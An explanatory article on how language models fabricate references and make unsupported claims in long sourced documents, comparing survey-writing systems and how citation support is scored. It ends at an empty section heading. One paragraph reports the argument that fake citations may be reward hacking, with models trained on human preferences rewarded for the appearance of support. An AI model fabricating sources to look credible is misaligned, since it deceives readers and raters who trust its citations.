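# Grounding language-model writing in a structured evidence base: when notes, comparisons and source links reduce fabricated claims

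## What goes wrong when a language model writes a long sourced document?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People use these models to write long documents such as literature reviews, policy reports and legal memoranda, in which readers expect each factual statement to rest on a source they can look up. The prose is usually fluent, but the sourcing is less dependable. Researchers use the word *hallucination* for content that a model states as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources.

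In one family of remedies, a model first reads the sources and produces notes on them, comparisons between them, and links from each note to its source document. A model then writes the text from this stored material. The extra stage might keep unsupported statements out of the finished text, or it might only add another place for mistakes. Which happens depends a good deal on the kind of mistake.

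### Three kinds of error

Suppose a model writes a report on street trees and summer heat (the examples here are invented). It cites a 2019 article on tree cover and night-time temperatures that does not exist, although the title is plausible, the journal is real and the named author works on urban climate. This is a *fabricated reference*. A page later, the model writes that street trees cut heat deaths by a fifth and cites a real study, but the researchers measured only the temperature of asphalt on August afternoons in one city and had no data on deaths. This is an *unsupported claim*, because the source does not support the statement. The model also writes, without giving a source, that most European cities have doubled their tree planting since 2010. That may be true, but a reader cannot tell from the report.

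A fabricated reference is easy to catch by searching bibliographic databases for its title. The checker needs to compare titles, not just click the link, because a fabricated reference can include a working DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote reviews on mental health and fabricated 35 of its 176 citations. It gave DOIs for 33 of those, and 21 of the DOIs led to unrelated papers. A failed search is weaker evidence of fabrication when the reference has no DOI, since no database indexes everything. When there is a DOI, the lookup is very reliable. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, a hand check of 143 DOIs that an automated search had failed to find showed that none of them existed.

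Checking that a cited work exists doesn't catch unsupported claims. Someone has to open the work, find the relevant passage and judge whether it supports the claim. Often it does so only in part. The claim may report the right finding for the wrong population, or present a correlation as a cause. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this mismatch between claim and source as both more common and harder to detect than an invented reference. The usual measures of it are citation recall, which counts how many claims their sources support, and citation precision, which counts how many citations bear on their claims. A claim with no source is even harder to check, because the checker must look for evidence from scratch.

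Reducing one kind of error can increase another. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with four systems under different instructions. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references, while unconstrained prompts more often produced unsupported statements. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because a model required to cite a reference for every sentence will do so even when it has no good source.

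### Why a model can invent a reference

During training, a program adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model's predictions fit an enormous body of text. To write, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats, without checking whether the sources it cites exist.

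References follow a regular format of surnames, a year, a title in the field's vocabulary and a journal. A model that has learned this format can fill it in whether or not the result matches a real paper. The model's most likely output is correct for a reference that appeared many thousands of times in the training text, but may blend several papers for one that appeared only twice.

The errors seem to mix real and invented details. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, found that when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it gave the right journal 97.1% of the time but the right author list only 51.7% of the time. The wrong lists typically had the correct first author and invented co-authors.

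Training on human preferences may also contribute to fabricated citations, alongside the model's inability to recall sources. A fabricated citation looks as good as a real one to a rater who does not check it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that such training may therefore reward the appearance of support. If inability to recall is the whole explanation, a model should behave much the same on questions whose sources are real but obscure as on questions that have no correct source, since it cannot supply a correct source in either case. If the reward matters, fabrication should also change between versions of the same model from before and after preference training.

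*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) pooled six studies of the first ChatGPT models, in use in early 2023, and found that 51% of 732 citations were fabricated. *Large Language Models for Automated Literature Review* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2024; later presented at the EMNLP 2025 conference) ran a much larger test, based on 1,105 expert reviews from the 51 journals of the publisher Annual Reviews. It set five models two tasks that involved references. In one, the model was given a review's title and keywords and had to list the ten most relevant studies. In the other, it was also given the abstract and had to write a review of about 1,000 words with ten citations.

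A program then searched for each reference in Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. It accepted a reference as real if the title and at least one other detail matched, or if the title was wrong but three other details matched. This check agreed with human judgement on 86% of a sample of 100 references. For the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51.6% of references were real in the bare list and 59.1% while writing. GPT-4o rose from 21.7% to 50.6%. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, stayed under 5% even while writing.

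Tang and colleagues suggest that the review text and its references constrain each other. They may be right, but the writing task also supplied the abstract, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of writing. They also found that accuracy was higher in disciplines where the papers the models got right had more citations, as one would expect if repetition in the training text helps. The correlations were moderate (0.40 and 0.51 for the two models they report) and were based on only six disciplines.

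These models are old, and results for newer ones are mixed. Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, all without web search, to supply it. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that was in none of four bibliographic indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer about half the prompts. Of the answers it did give, 21.3% were fabrications.

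Still newer models have done far better in other tests. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, reran prompts from 2023 on which GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its citations. They found that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricate any, though some other models still do. *NitiBench+* (2026) reports an invented-citation rate of 0.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra when they answered questions about Thai law from memory.

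Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the gap. A model writing a short review can choose famous works, and a statute book is a small, much-quoted body of text. A model filling in a blank in a narrow biomedical passage has neither advantage. Invention from memory is therefore becoming less of a problem for the strongest models on familiar topics, but it remains a serious one for small models and obscure topics.

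### Fabricated references in print

Laboratory rates do not measure how many fake references get past human authors and editors. Zhao and colleagues searched for such fakes among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

The researchers searched for every cited title in an index built from two large databases, which matched 95.1% of references. A language model then set aside items that were not academic works, such as news stories, and cleaned up badly extracted titles for a second search. That left 1.54% unmatched, and a final search in Google Scholar reduced that share further. Some references fail every search for reasons other than fabrication, and this was true before ChatGPT existed. The researchers therefore took the unmatched rate up to late 2022, which was fairly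 flat, as the normal level of error and counted only the excess as fabricated.

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science and law. Projecting to the end of the year gives 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections for 2025. Most of the growth came from papers in which fewer than a tenth of the references failed to match. Peer review did not stop many of the fabricated references. Of the unmatched references in bioRxiv preprints traced to journals, 85.3% remained in the published version.

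The estimate is conservative. It covers only four collections, a fraction of the literature. It does not count misspellings or formatting errors, and it counts only titles that do not exist, so it misses real titles with invented authors. A fake title that several papers had already copied could also be missed, because the Google Scholar step accepted titles cited by multiple papers. The baseline is less reliable. If ordinary matching failures rose after 2022 for an unrelated reason, the excess would include them. But fields and papers with stronger signs of machine-written prose also had more unmatched references, which is evidence against an unrelated cause.

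A second audit, also led by Topaz, appeared as a research letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team compared each of 97.1 million references in PubMed Central's open-access collection with the record under its claimed identifier, then searched four databases for those that didn't match. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 it was one paper in 458, and for early 2026 (the audit covered seven weeks of that year) it was one in 277. The rate was higher for review articles than for other papers (16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000), though part of the difference may be because reviews tend to have longer reference lists. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake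 citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when the audit ended.

The two audits agree on the direction, but their counts differ widely. Zhao's team estimates 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what the *Lancet* team found in more than three years. Much of the difference must come from what each audit could detect. As Practical Neurology notes, the *Lancet* audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, and the team measured how often its flags were right (91%) but not how many fakes it missed. Its count is best read as a minimum, based on individually checked cases.

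How the fabricated references get in is less certain. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the project began after a chatbot polishing one of Topaz's commentaries inserted a reference that did not exist. Topaz's checks missed it, but a journal editor caught it. Tay, a librarian, attributes nearly all fabrications to general-purpose chatbots that do not look references up. Zhao's team is less sure, because the steepest rise began only in mid-2024, some 18 months after ChatGPT's release, when tools with built-in search were spreading. The *Lancet* paper points to the delay between submission and publication, but that can hardly be the whole reason, since preprints show the same timing without that delay. None of these authors observed how the references were produced.

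### What retrieval adds, and what notes might add

*Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, searches a collection (the web, a database of papers, a firm's own files) for passages relevant to the request before the model writes. It places them in the model's input, usually with their bibliographic details. The model can then copy a title from the input, which is far easier than rebuilding one from its parameters. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models received a list of papers and chose about ten to cite. In the first round, at most 1.2% of any model's citations were to anything off the list, even for small models such as GPT-4.1 mini. Retrieval only helps if the search is run, and in *NitiBench+* several small models seldom or never called the search tool they had and kept inventing sections of law.

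Retrieval does much less to ensure that a sentence accurately reports its source. The model still composes the sentence by prediction, and the retrieved passage is only one influence on the result. The model could have the asphalt study in its input, cite it correctly, and still make the claim about deaths.

A long document such as a literature review may draw on a hundred papers, and its most useful sentences say which results agree, which rest on different methods, and which failed to replicate. Often no single passage in the sources makes these comparisons, so a search can't retrieve them. The model then has to work them out from scattered passages while also writing the paragraph.

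This is an argument for using an *intermediate representation*, meaning anything a system makes from the sources before drafting, such as notes, tables, clusters, graphs or an outline. A *paper-level note* summarises one source under fixed headings, such as its methods, results, assumptions and limits. A *cluster-level comparison* sets a group of related sources side by side. *Source links* connect each entry to the document it came from, or to the *source passage*, which is the original wording. The system stores these together as an *evidence base*, and the writing model works from it. DeepSurvey, for example, separates analysis from writing in this way.

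Notes, comparisons and source links might help prevent the error in the street-tree example. A note on the asphalt study would record that it measured surface temperatures in one city, only in the afternoon, and collected no health data. Nothing in that note would suggest that street trees cut deaths by a fifth. A comparison of six such studies might show that only one measured mortality, a fact worth reporting that a search for passages could easily miss. A checker who doubts a sentence can follow its link to the original wording.

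But a model also writes the notes, by the same process of prediction. If the note on the asphalt study wrongly lists lower mortality among its results, the writing model will repeat that false claim with a valid link to the study.

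## How does a system that separates analysis from writing work?

DeepSurvey (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) writes literature surveys, which review the research on a topic. The researchers designed it mainly for AI agents that read up on a field before running experiments in it. They expect these agents to know the standard material already and to gain more from close analysis. They also worry that an agent will pick up an unsupported claim from a survey and build on it. DeepSurvey makes almost every kind of intermediate representation used elsewhere, and the team published sample notes and several of the system's prompts, which show what passes from one stage to the next.

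The first three of the five stages only build the evidence base, the fourth writes the survey, and the fifth revises it. Yang and colleagues separate analysis from generation to allow "deeper reasoning without overwhelming the writing model". Part of the problem is the length of the source papers. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SurveyX*, put the average paper at about 10,000 tokens. At that length, the 68 or so papers behind a DeepSurvey survey would total about 680,000 tokens, more than the 512,000 the system allows in a single call to its model.

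### Finding and reading the papers

The user supplies a topic, and the system searches Semantic Scholar for it. A model then discards off-topic results, leaving at most 15 seed papers. The search can miss relevant papers that use different terms, such as one on "urban canopy" when the query was "street trees". So the system also follows citations one step from the seeds, to the papers they cite and the papers that cite them.

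Citations also lead to many irrelevant papers, since authors cite their software and statistical methods. The system filters these out in two steps. First, a small model turns each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and the system drops papers whose embeddings are far from the topic's. This step takes little compute and is deliberately lenient. A language model then ranks the remaining papers and removes the irrelevant ones. The system keeps at most 20 extra papers per seed.

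The search limits what later stages can truthfully conclude. If a comparison shows that only one of six studies measured deaths, that is true of the six studies the system found, but the search may have missed others.

Next, a program converts each PDF into plain text. A model reads the whole paper and writes a paper-level note, which Yang and colleagues call a keynote. The note covers the paper's contributions, methods, experiments, assumptions and limitations, with no fixed template, so notes can suit different fields. The system reads full texts because abstracts leave out or compress many details that a comparison needs. When it cannot get the full text, which is common in some fields, it uses the abstract or a very short summary instead. Such a note may well list no limitations, and a writing model could treat this gap as evidence that the study has none.

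One published sample is a note on AutoSurvey, a 2024 system that retrieves papers for each subsection of a survey and drafts the subsections in parallel. Most of the note's ten fields report the paper's content, for example that AutoSurvey searches a database of 530,000 papers. None of the ten points to a page or passage, so the source link leads only to the paper as a whole.

The "critical reflections" field is more worrying because it seems to contain the model's own assessments, for instance that AutoSurvey's way of merging sections may make the text less coherent. That assessment may be fair, but if the writing model repeats it and cites the AutoSurvey paper, the claim is unsupported unless the paper also makes it. This can happen even when the note, link and paper are all genuine.

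DeepSurvey also reads the code that some papers publish. A model summarises each repository as pseudocode (a plain outline of what the program does) and then writes reports on it. Every claim in a code report must refer to a specific component of the pseudocode. These links are more specific than the ones for papers, but they lead to pseudocode that a model wrote.

### Clusters and comparisons

A model reads the notes in batches and proposes themes, which it merges, splits or extends as new batches come in. At this stage, it is prompted not to mention specific papers. A separate step assigns the papers to themes, and a paper can belong to several. In a sample run on automated survey writing, the system formed 12 themes of 5 to 33 papers each.

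A verification step then checks for papers the model left out and assignments it invented, and has the model try again if it finds any. This check can be exact because the system gives every paper a single identifier, which is either in the collection or not. The check can't determine whether a real paper belongs under its assigned theme, because that is a matter of judgement.

The system then builds three kinds of comparison for each cluster, including a relation graph and a comparison table. The *relation graph* records how papers build on one another and labels each link with a type, such as foundation, extension or substitution. For example, a street-tree study that repeats an earlier one and adds night-time readings would count as an extension. The *comparison table* has one row per paper, starting with its identifier, and shared columns. The sample table covers ways of evaluating surveys,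 with columns for focus, method, scope and main innovation.

The third kind is a set of guided questions and answers. The system poses a question about the cluster and answers it from the relevant papers, citing them by name. One sample question asks how systems that plan a survey with an explicit hierarchy compare with systems that refine an outline step by step. The system answers that hierarchies give better structure but cost more. It cites a source for each system it mentions, but it gives a cost figure for only one hierarchical system, about $0.94 per topic, and none for the step-by-step systems.

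The system also compares whole clusters with each other. Every analysis must cite its source papers, and a monitoring step looks for citations to papers that aren't in the collection. This catches invented sources, but it would not catch the lopsided cost comparison, which cites only real papers.

### From outline to finished text

A model drafts an outline from the cluster analyses and the notes, then revises it against further notes. Each subsection gets a title and a description of its scope. Another step assigns papers to the sections and subsections. Yang and colleagues intend each piece of writing to depend only on the papers assigned to it.

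The published material suggests the boundary is looser than that. The drafting prompt includes "other relevant papers" alongside the assigned ones. In the sample outline, several subsections have no assigned papers. Another subsection's description mentions SurveyX, but the SurveyX paper is missing from its list. To write that passage, the model would need to find SurveyX among the extra papers or rely on the outline's one-line description of it.

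The drafting model receives the outline, the subsection's description, the relevant cluster analyses and the notes on the assigned papers, but not source passages. Its prompt allows it to cite only papers that appear in the input, but also sets a minimum number of different papers for each subsection and encourages it to cite more. The model cites papers by full title. Yang and colleagues also tried numeric identifiers and got fewer valid citations, probably because titles, unlike numbers, indicate what a paper is about.

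After the model writes each paragraph, the system checks its citations against the assigned papers for authenticity and consistency. A program can test authenticity by looking up the cited title in a list, but checking consistency requires judgement. If a paragraph fails, the model writes it again with a list of recent errors in its prompt.

Refinement begins once a full draft exists. A planning agent (a model that chooses its own next step from a set of tools) inspects the draft and uses other components to fetch evidence, review the text or revise it. It first checks claims in subsections against their citations, then works on the organisation of sections and the coherence of the whole draft. The component that fetches evidence can return passages from the source papers as well as notes. After note-taking, this is the main way the papers' original wording re-enters the process, and it happens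 only if the planning agent requests it.

### One claim from source to sentence

The table below follows a claim from the asphalt study, with an invented result, through a system like DeepSurvey. In this example, the model drops one word when it writes the note, and every later stage works correctly. The study of parks, also invented, measured air temperature.

| Stage | What it contains | Link stored | What a checker can test |
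|---|---|---|---|
| Source passage | "On clear August afternoons, asphalt under street trees was 12 °C cooler than asphalt in the sun." | The paper's identifier | Whether the paper exists |
| Paper-level note | "Street trees lower summer temperatures by 12 °C." | From the note to the paper, with no page | Whether the paper reports 12 °C, and of what |
| Comparison table | Street trees: 12 °C. Parks: 1 °C. | From each row to its paper | Whether the rows match the notes, and whether both figures measure the same thing |
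| Sentence in the survey | "Street trees cool cities far more than parks do." | From the sentence to both papers, by title | Whether both titles are on the list, whether the sentence matches the table, and whether the papers support it |

The finished sentence is wrong because the temperature of a road surface and the temperature of the air in a park are not comparable. It still passes most of the tests, because both papers exist, both titles are on the list, the table matches the notes and the sentence matches the table. The evidence base contains little sign of the error, except perhaps that one note specifies air temperature and the other doesn't specify the kind of temperature. A checker has to open the asphalt paper to find the error.

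If the note had kept the word "asphalt" and the table had dropped it, a reader could have found the error by comparing the two, without opening the paper. The intermediate links therefore help catch errors introduced after the notes are written. Catching errors in the notes themselves requires the link to the source. A link to the exact passage would let the reader check one line instead of searching perhaps twenty pages of the paper for it.

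### Four hypotheses about fabrication

Yang and colleagues say that working from structured representations limits hallucination. The design could do this in at least four ways, though each is a hypothesis and may make no difference.

The simplest explanation for why separating analysis from writing might help is that the model has less text to read. A DeepSurvey subsection cites about eight papers, so the model that drafts it can work from a few notes instead of several dozen full texts. Earlier research cited in the DeepSurvey paper found that models use long inputs poorly even when those inputs contain the right passage. If the benefit comes only from the shorter input and not from the analysis, excerpts from the papers should work as well as notes of the same length. A drawback of giving the model fewer papers is that it may miss a study that contradicts a claim because that study is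 on another subsection's list.

A closed list of citable works is aimed directly at preventing fabricated references, as retrieval is, and it needs no notes. A program can also reject any title that is not on the list. However, the list might increase unsupported claims if the model must also include a minimum number of citations. A model that must cite five papers from the list could meet the quota by citing a real paper that does not support the claim.

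Comparing studies before drafting might help with claims that span several papers, because the model no longer has to compare and write at the same time. If this explanation is right, the improvement should appear mostly in sentences that cite several sources, with little change in those about a single study. But if a comparison is wrong, every section that draws on it will repeat the error.

Unlike notes and comparisons, source links do not change what the model writes. They can reduce errors only when a person or a later stage of the system follows them and corrects the text. An experiment to test this would need to count unsupported claims before and after checking and record how long the checks took. Links that nobody follows could do harm if readers assume that someone has checked them.

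These explanations are hard to tell apart because a system like DeepSurvey introduces all four changes together. If its surveys contain fewer unsupported claims than a simpler system's, any of the four changes, or better search, could be the reason.

### How much of the source the writer sees in other systems

Systems built for the same task differ in what they store and in how much of the papers' own wording reaches the writing model. *LiRA* (Go, Ly and colleagues, 2025) is at one end of this range because its writer works directly from the papers. It divides the work by role. One agent drafts an outline from up to 50 references and suggests papers for each section. Another writes each subsection from the titles, abstracts or full texts that best match the subsection's description, normally no more than a quarter of the collection. An editor improves the style without changing the factual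 content, and a reviewer can send work back up to three times.

LiRA stores its outline and the reviewer's feedback, but it does not rely on notes in place of the papers. It therefore has two of the four features, a smaller context and a known set of references, but no separate comparison stage. Like DeepSurvey, it cites papers by full title. Go and colleagues removed any invented titles when they evaluated the output, so the design alone does not prevent them.

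A system can also keep a memory that has little to do with the evidence. *SurveyGen-I* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory that stores the subsections already written and their technical terms, so that later subsections stay consistent with earlier ones. The writer still receives passages retrieved from the papers. This consistency does not protect against false claims, and might help one spread from an early subsection to a later one.

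SurveyGen-I tries to trace second-hand claims to the papers they came from. A retrieved passage often credits a result to another paper with a marker such as "[23]". If a model identifies that paper as the original source of the result, the system looks it up, adds its abstract to the writer's input and stores a link to the passage that cited it. The writer can then cite the study that produced the finding instead of one that mentions it, although the abstract may not contain the finding.

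*Structure-Guided Memory Consolidation for Mitigating Compounding Errors in Literature Review Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes SGMC, a system that gives its writing component extracts from the papers it retrieves. A poor search can lead to a poor outline and then to an off-topic draft. To address this, SGMC's *tree memory* alternates between searching and outlining. The system retrieves papers on the topic, proposes sections from their titles and abstracts, and searches again for any section that will exceed 500 words. This produces an outline with papers attached at each level.

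A *hub memory* then collects evidence for each part of the outline. One agent extracts short snippets from relevant pages of the full texts, and another writes a draft from them. The first agent then uses the draft to look for further snippets in the papers, and the writer revises the draft with what it finds. The cycle stops when two successive drafts share most of their words, or after a set number of rounds. Returning to the papers each round gives the system a chance to correct a bad snippet, whereas a system that reads each paper once may be unable to correct a bad note. A third memory stores past feedback, and the system turns the feedback that led to the fewest further revisions into a checklist for later work.

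*STRUCTSURVEY* (Pedinotti and Santus, 2026) gives the writer the papers' own wording, but only from their abstracts. The system attaches a search instruction to each section of the outline. Some instructions retrieve abstracts. Others, called structured queries, have a model extract specific kinds of information from the abstracts, such as all datasets grouped by task, all tasks connected with one named model, or all pairs of a model and the task it performs. The system merges the answers into one graph of the field, which grows as the outline gets more detailed.

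The writer receives this graph as text, together with the retrieved abstracts. The text lists the extracted items by category, the relations between them and how often each occurs. As Pedinotti and Santus describe it, the list does not record which paper a relation came from, so a checker would have to find the source among the abstracts. They used abstracts instead of full papers to save money and to keep their comparison with another system fair. As a result, the graph can't include a condition stated only in the body of a paper, such as "in one city, on asphalt".

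SurveyG, described in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework with Hierarchical Citation Graph for Automated Survey Generation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), puts more layers of summary between the source and the writer. It links papers by citation and by similarity of content, then sorts them into three groups. The *foundation* papers are those with the highest scores, calculated as citations divided by one plus the paper's age in years. A five-year-old paper with 300 citations scores 50, and a one-year-old paper with 120 scores 60. The rest are *development* papers if they appeared before a chosen year and *frontier* papers if they appeared later. Because the sorting depends on dates and citation counts, it doesn't directly show which ideas led to which.

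A model summarises each paper, then each community of closely connected papers within a group. It also follows the links outward from each foundation paper, summarises that paper with the development papers they lead to, and then summarises the result with the frontier papers. A model has therefore restated a development paper's finding three times before it reaches the writer along this path. Each subsection of the outline has "proof" identifiers, but these refer to the summaries, so a checker has to trace the summaries back to the papers. The writer also gets material from a database of the full papers, through searches that an evaluating agent suggests.

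SurveyX relies most heavily on its notes. Its *attribute trees* are notes with fixed headings, and Liang and colleagues designed one template each for papers that present a method, a benchmark, a theory or a survey. The benchmark template, for instance, covers where the data came from, what the metrics measure and whether the results are statistically significant. Fixed headings make missing answers visible and make two notes of the same type easy to line up in a table. They suit some fields better than others. The asphalt study is an observational study of streets, for example, and none of the four templates has a heading for location or season. A last heading for other information could hold such details if the model includes them.

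Together, the trees form an "attribute forest", which replaces the papers' full text in the rest of the process. A model uses the trees to produce hints about what each paper can contribute, then builds the detailed outline from these hints. After drafting, a rewriting module searches the forest for material related to each paragraph, removes citations that seem irrelevant and adds better ones. This step is the system's main check on its citations, and it compares one model-written text with another. For the sentence about street trees and parks, it would retrieve the note with the 12 °C figure and find that the two agree.

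## How is it measured whether claims rest on their sources?

A reader can check whether a sentence is supported by opening the paper it cites. To compare systems, researchers have to repeat that check on thousands of sentences and reduce the results to a score, which they do in many ways. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, by Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, reviews 134 papers on generating text with evidence and counts 300 evaluation metrics.

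Some common figures, such as citation density and the number of distinct references, do not measure whether sources support the claims that cite them. Chen and colleagues report that SurveyGen-I has a citation density 27% higher than the strongest rival's and more than twice as many distinct references. A system could raise both figures by citing irrelevant papers. Developers of survey-writing systems who do test support mostly use a protocol from the 2024 AutoSurvey paper.

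### Recall, precision and valid citations

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *AutoSurvey*, adapted two measures from earlier research on question answering. They treat every sentence with at least one citation as a claim. For a claim *c* and the set *R* of papers it cites, a model decides whether the papers together support the claim. The verdict, h(*c*, *R*), is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Citation recall is the average verdict:

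recall = sum of h(*c*, *R*) over all claims ÷ number of claims

Citation precision is scored separately for each citation. A citation counts only if the claim's cited papers together support it, that is, h(*c*, *R*) = 1. In addition, the cited paper must either support the claim on its own or be one without which the remaining papers don't support the claim.

precision = number of citations that count ÷ number of citations

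Yang and colleagues add the valid citation ratio, the share of citations that a program can match to a real paper. Fabricated and badly formatted references both lower it.

Here is an invented paragraph with four claims and six citations. Paper A is the asphalt study from earlier, which has no data on deaths.

| Claim | Papers cited | Do they support it together? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
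| Street trees cool the asphalt beneath them. | A | Yes | A |
| They do so in both Seville and Oslo. | B (Seville only), C (Oslo only) | Yes | B and C |
| Parks are cooler than the streets around them. | D (park temperatures), E (planting costs) | Yes | D |
| Street trees cut heat deaths by a fifth. | A | No | None |

Three of the four claims have support, so recall is 3/4, or 0.75. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 4/6, or about 0.67. B and C both count because the claim needs both. E does not count because it supports nothing and D is enough on its own. All six citations lead to real papers, so the valid citation ratio is 1, even though the claim about deaths is false.

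The definition of a claim lets a system raise its scores by removing citations. If the system deletes the last citation but keeps the sentence about deaths, that sentence no longer counts as a claim. Recall rises to 3/3 and precision to 4/5, although the text is no more accurate and is harder to check.

Precision is also stricter than its name suggests. If a sentence makes two points and its only source supports one of them, the verdict is 0 and the citation counts as a failure, even though the paper is clearly relevant.

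The valid citation ratio can also be misleading. When AutoSurvey finishes a draft, a program replaces each cited title with the closest title in its database, so every citation leads to a real paper, as Wang and colleagues intended. But if the model invented the title, the program may substitute a paper that has little to do with the sentence. The sentence then cites a real paper that does not support it, and the ratio does not detect this.

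### How a language model judges support

The judge has to decide whether a given text supports a given statement, a task known as *natural language inference*. An evaluation program finds each sentence with a citation, fetches text from the cited papers and gives both to the judge. For the invented paragraph, the judge must give eight verdicts, one for each claim with all its citations and one for each of papers B, C, D and E alone.

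The result depends partly on how much of each paper the judge receives. A judge given only the abstract will reject a correct claim whose evidence appears later in the paper, which penalises systems that read full papers. A judge may also accept a true claim from prior knowledge when the text does not contain it.

Scores for human-written surveys roughly show how strict a judge is. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges and found support for 80% to 89% of the claims in human-written surveys, depending on length. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o on surveys from computer science conferences and got 93%. People do cite carelessly, but the judge probably also rejects some claims that their sources support, so a perfect score is not a realistic target.

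Wang and colleagues also examined 100 unsupported claims by hand. Of these, 51% stretched the source's conclusion too far, 39% cited a poorly matched source, and 10% misrepresented the source. One poor match cited a paper as the source for the EU's data protection regulation, which the paper only mentioned. These percentages show what to look for, but they do not give the judge's error rate. The three categories add up to 100%, so none of the claims was counted as wrongly rejected, and the check did not cover claims that the judge accepted.

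In a comparison with human experts, three PhD students ranked 20 generated surveys, and the models' combined ranking had a correlation of 0.54 with theirs. This is moderate agreement about which surveys are better overall, but it does not show whether the models judge individual citations correctly.

### The same systems with very different scores

The SGMC and DeepSurvey papers both use AutoSurvey and SurveyX as baselines. The two papers report very different scores for these baselines, even though they use the same definitions of recall and precision.

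| | Zhang and colleagues (SGMC) | Yang and colleagues (DeepSurvey) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSurvey, recall and precision | 0.825 and 0.774 | 0.440 and 0.342 |
| SurveyX, recall and precision | 0.857 and 0.784 | 0.194 and 0.125 |
| Judge | GPT-4o for SurveyX; GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro for AutoSurvey | MiMo-V2.5, an open model from Xiaomi |
| Writing model | Claude 3 Haiku for AutoSurvey; a GPT-4 model for SurveyX | MiMo-V2.5 for both |
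| Topics | 20, all about language models | 25, in five fields from biology to materials science |
| Implementation | Published scores for AutoSurvey; the offline version of SurveyX | The official software for both |

Zhang and colleagues report figures for surveys of about 8,000 tokens. They name GPT-4o as their judge, but their AutoSurvey scores are the ones that Wang and colleagues published in 2024. Liang and colleagues, who built SurveyX, also list AutoSurvey citation scores identical to the published ones, in their case for surveys of 64,000 tokens. The good AutoSurvey scores in these three papers therefore all come from one set of experiments and are not independent confirmation. SurveyX's small lead over AutoSurvey comes from comparing scores from different judges.

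Neither the SGMC paper nor the DeepSurvey paper isolates the reason for the gap, but other results in them show that the choice of topics affects recall. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their test at 64,000 tokens with the same judge on 195 other computer science topics, SurveyX's recall fell from 0.851 to 0.755 and SGMC's from 0.973 to 0.866. Moving outside computer science could lower recall further. AutoSurvey's original database holds only computer science papers. If Yang and colleagues kept that database, the system would have had little to cite on topics such as lactic acid bacteria, and its title-matching program would have picked poor substitutes.

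The choice of judge also affects the scores. Yang and colleagues report results with three other judges for DeepSurvey and four baselines, including SurveyForge, a survey-writing system from 2025. The table gives citation recall.

| Judge | DeepSurvey | AutoSurvey | SurveyForge | LiRA | SurveyX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.630 | 0.440 | 0.503 | 0.442 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.618 | 0.571 | 0.462 | 0.290 | 0.312 |
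| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.541 | 0.489 | 0.312 | 0.224 | 0.187 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 0.654 | 0.623 | 0.395 | 0.211 | 0.287 |

AutoSurvey's recall ranges from 0.440 to 0.623, and LiRA's halves from the top row to the bottom. SurveyForge scores higher than AutoSurvey under MiMo-V2.5 but lower under the other three judges. The last row probably reflects a different writer as well as a different judge, because DeepSurvey's content scores under MiMo-V2-Flash match those from an experiment in which that model also wrote the surveys.

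DeepSurvey comes first every time, which is good evidence that it beats these baselines on this measure, but the size of its lead is much less certain. Yang and colleagues highlight a recall 25% higher than the strongest baseline's, while the other judges put the lead between 5% and 11%. DeepSurvey's recall also varies from run to run. Its standard deviation under MiMo-V2.5 is about 0.05, as large as its lead over AutoSurvey under GPT-5-mini.

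The larger lead may be due to MiMo-V2.5 both writing and judging the surveys. DeepSurvey has its model check claims against citations and revise them, so if the same model then scores the result, it may approve text it has already approved. The smaller leads under GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash fit this explanation, but the even smaller lead under MiMo-V2-Flash does not if that model also wrote and judged the surveys.

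AutoSurvey's score does not return to 0.82, or SurveyX's to 0.86, with any of these judges. The rest of the gap must come from the topics, the writing model, the software or some combination of them. Scores from different papers therefore can't be compared, even when they share a name and formula. Comparisons within one table are safer if the researchers ran every system themselves and used one judge throughout.

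### DeepSurvey's own scores

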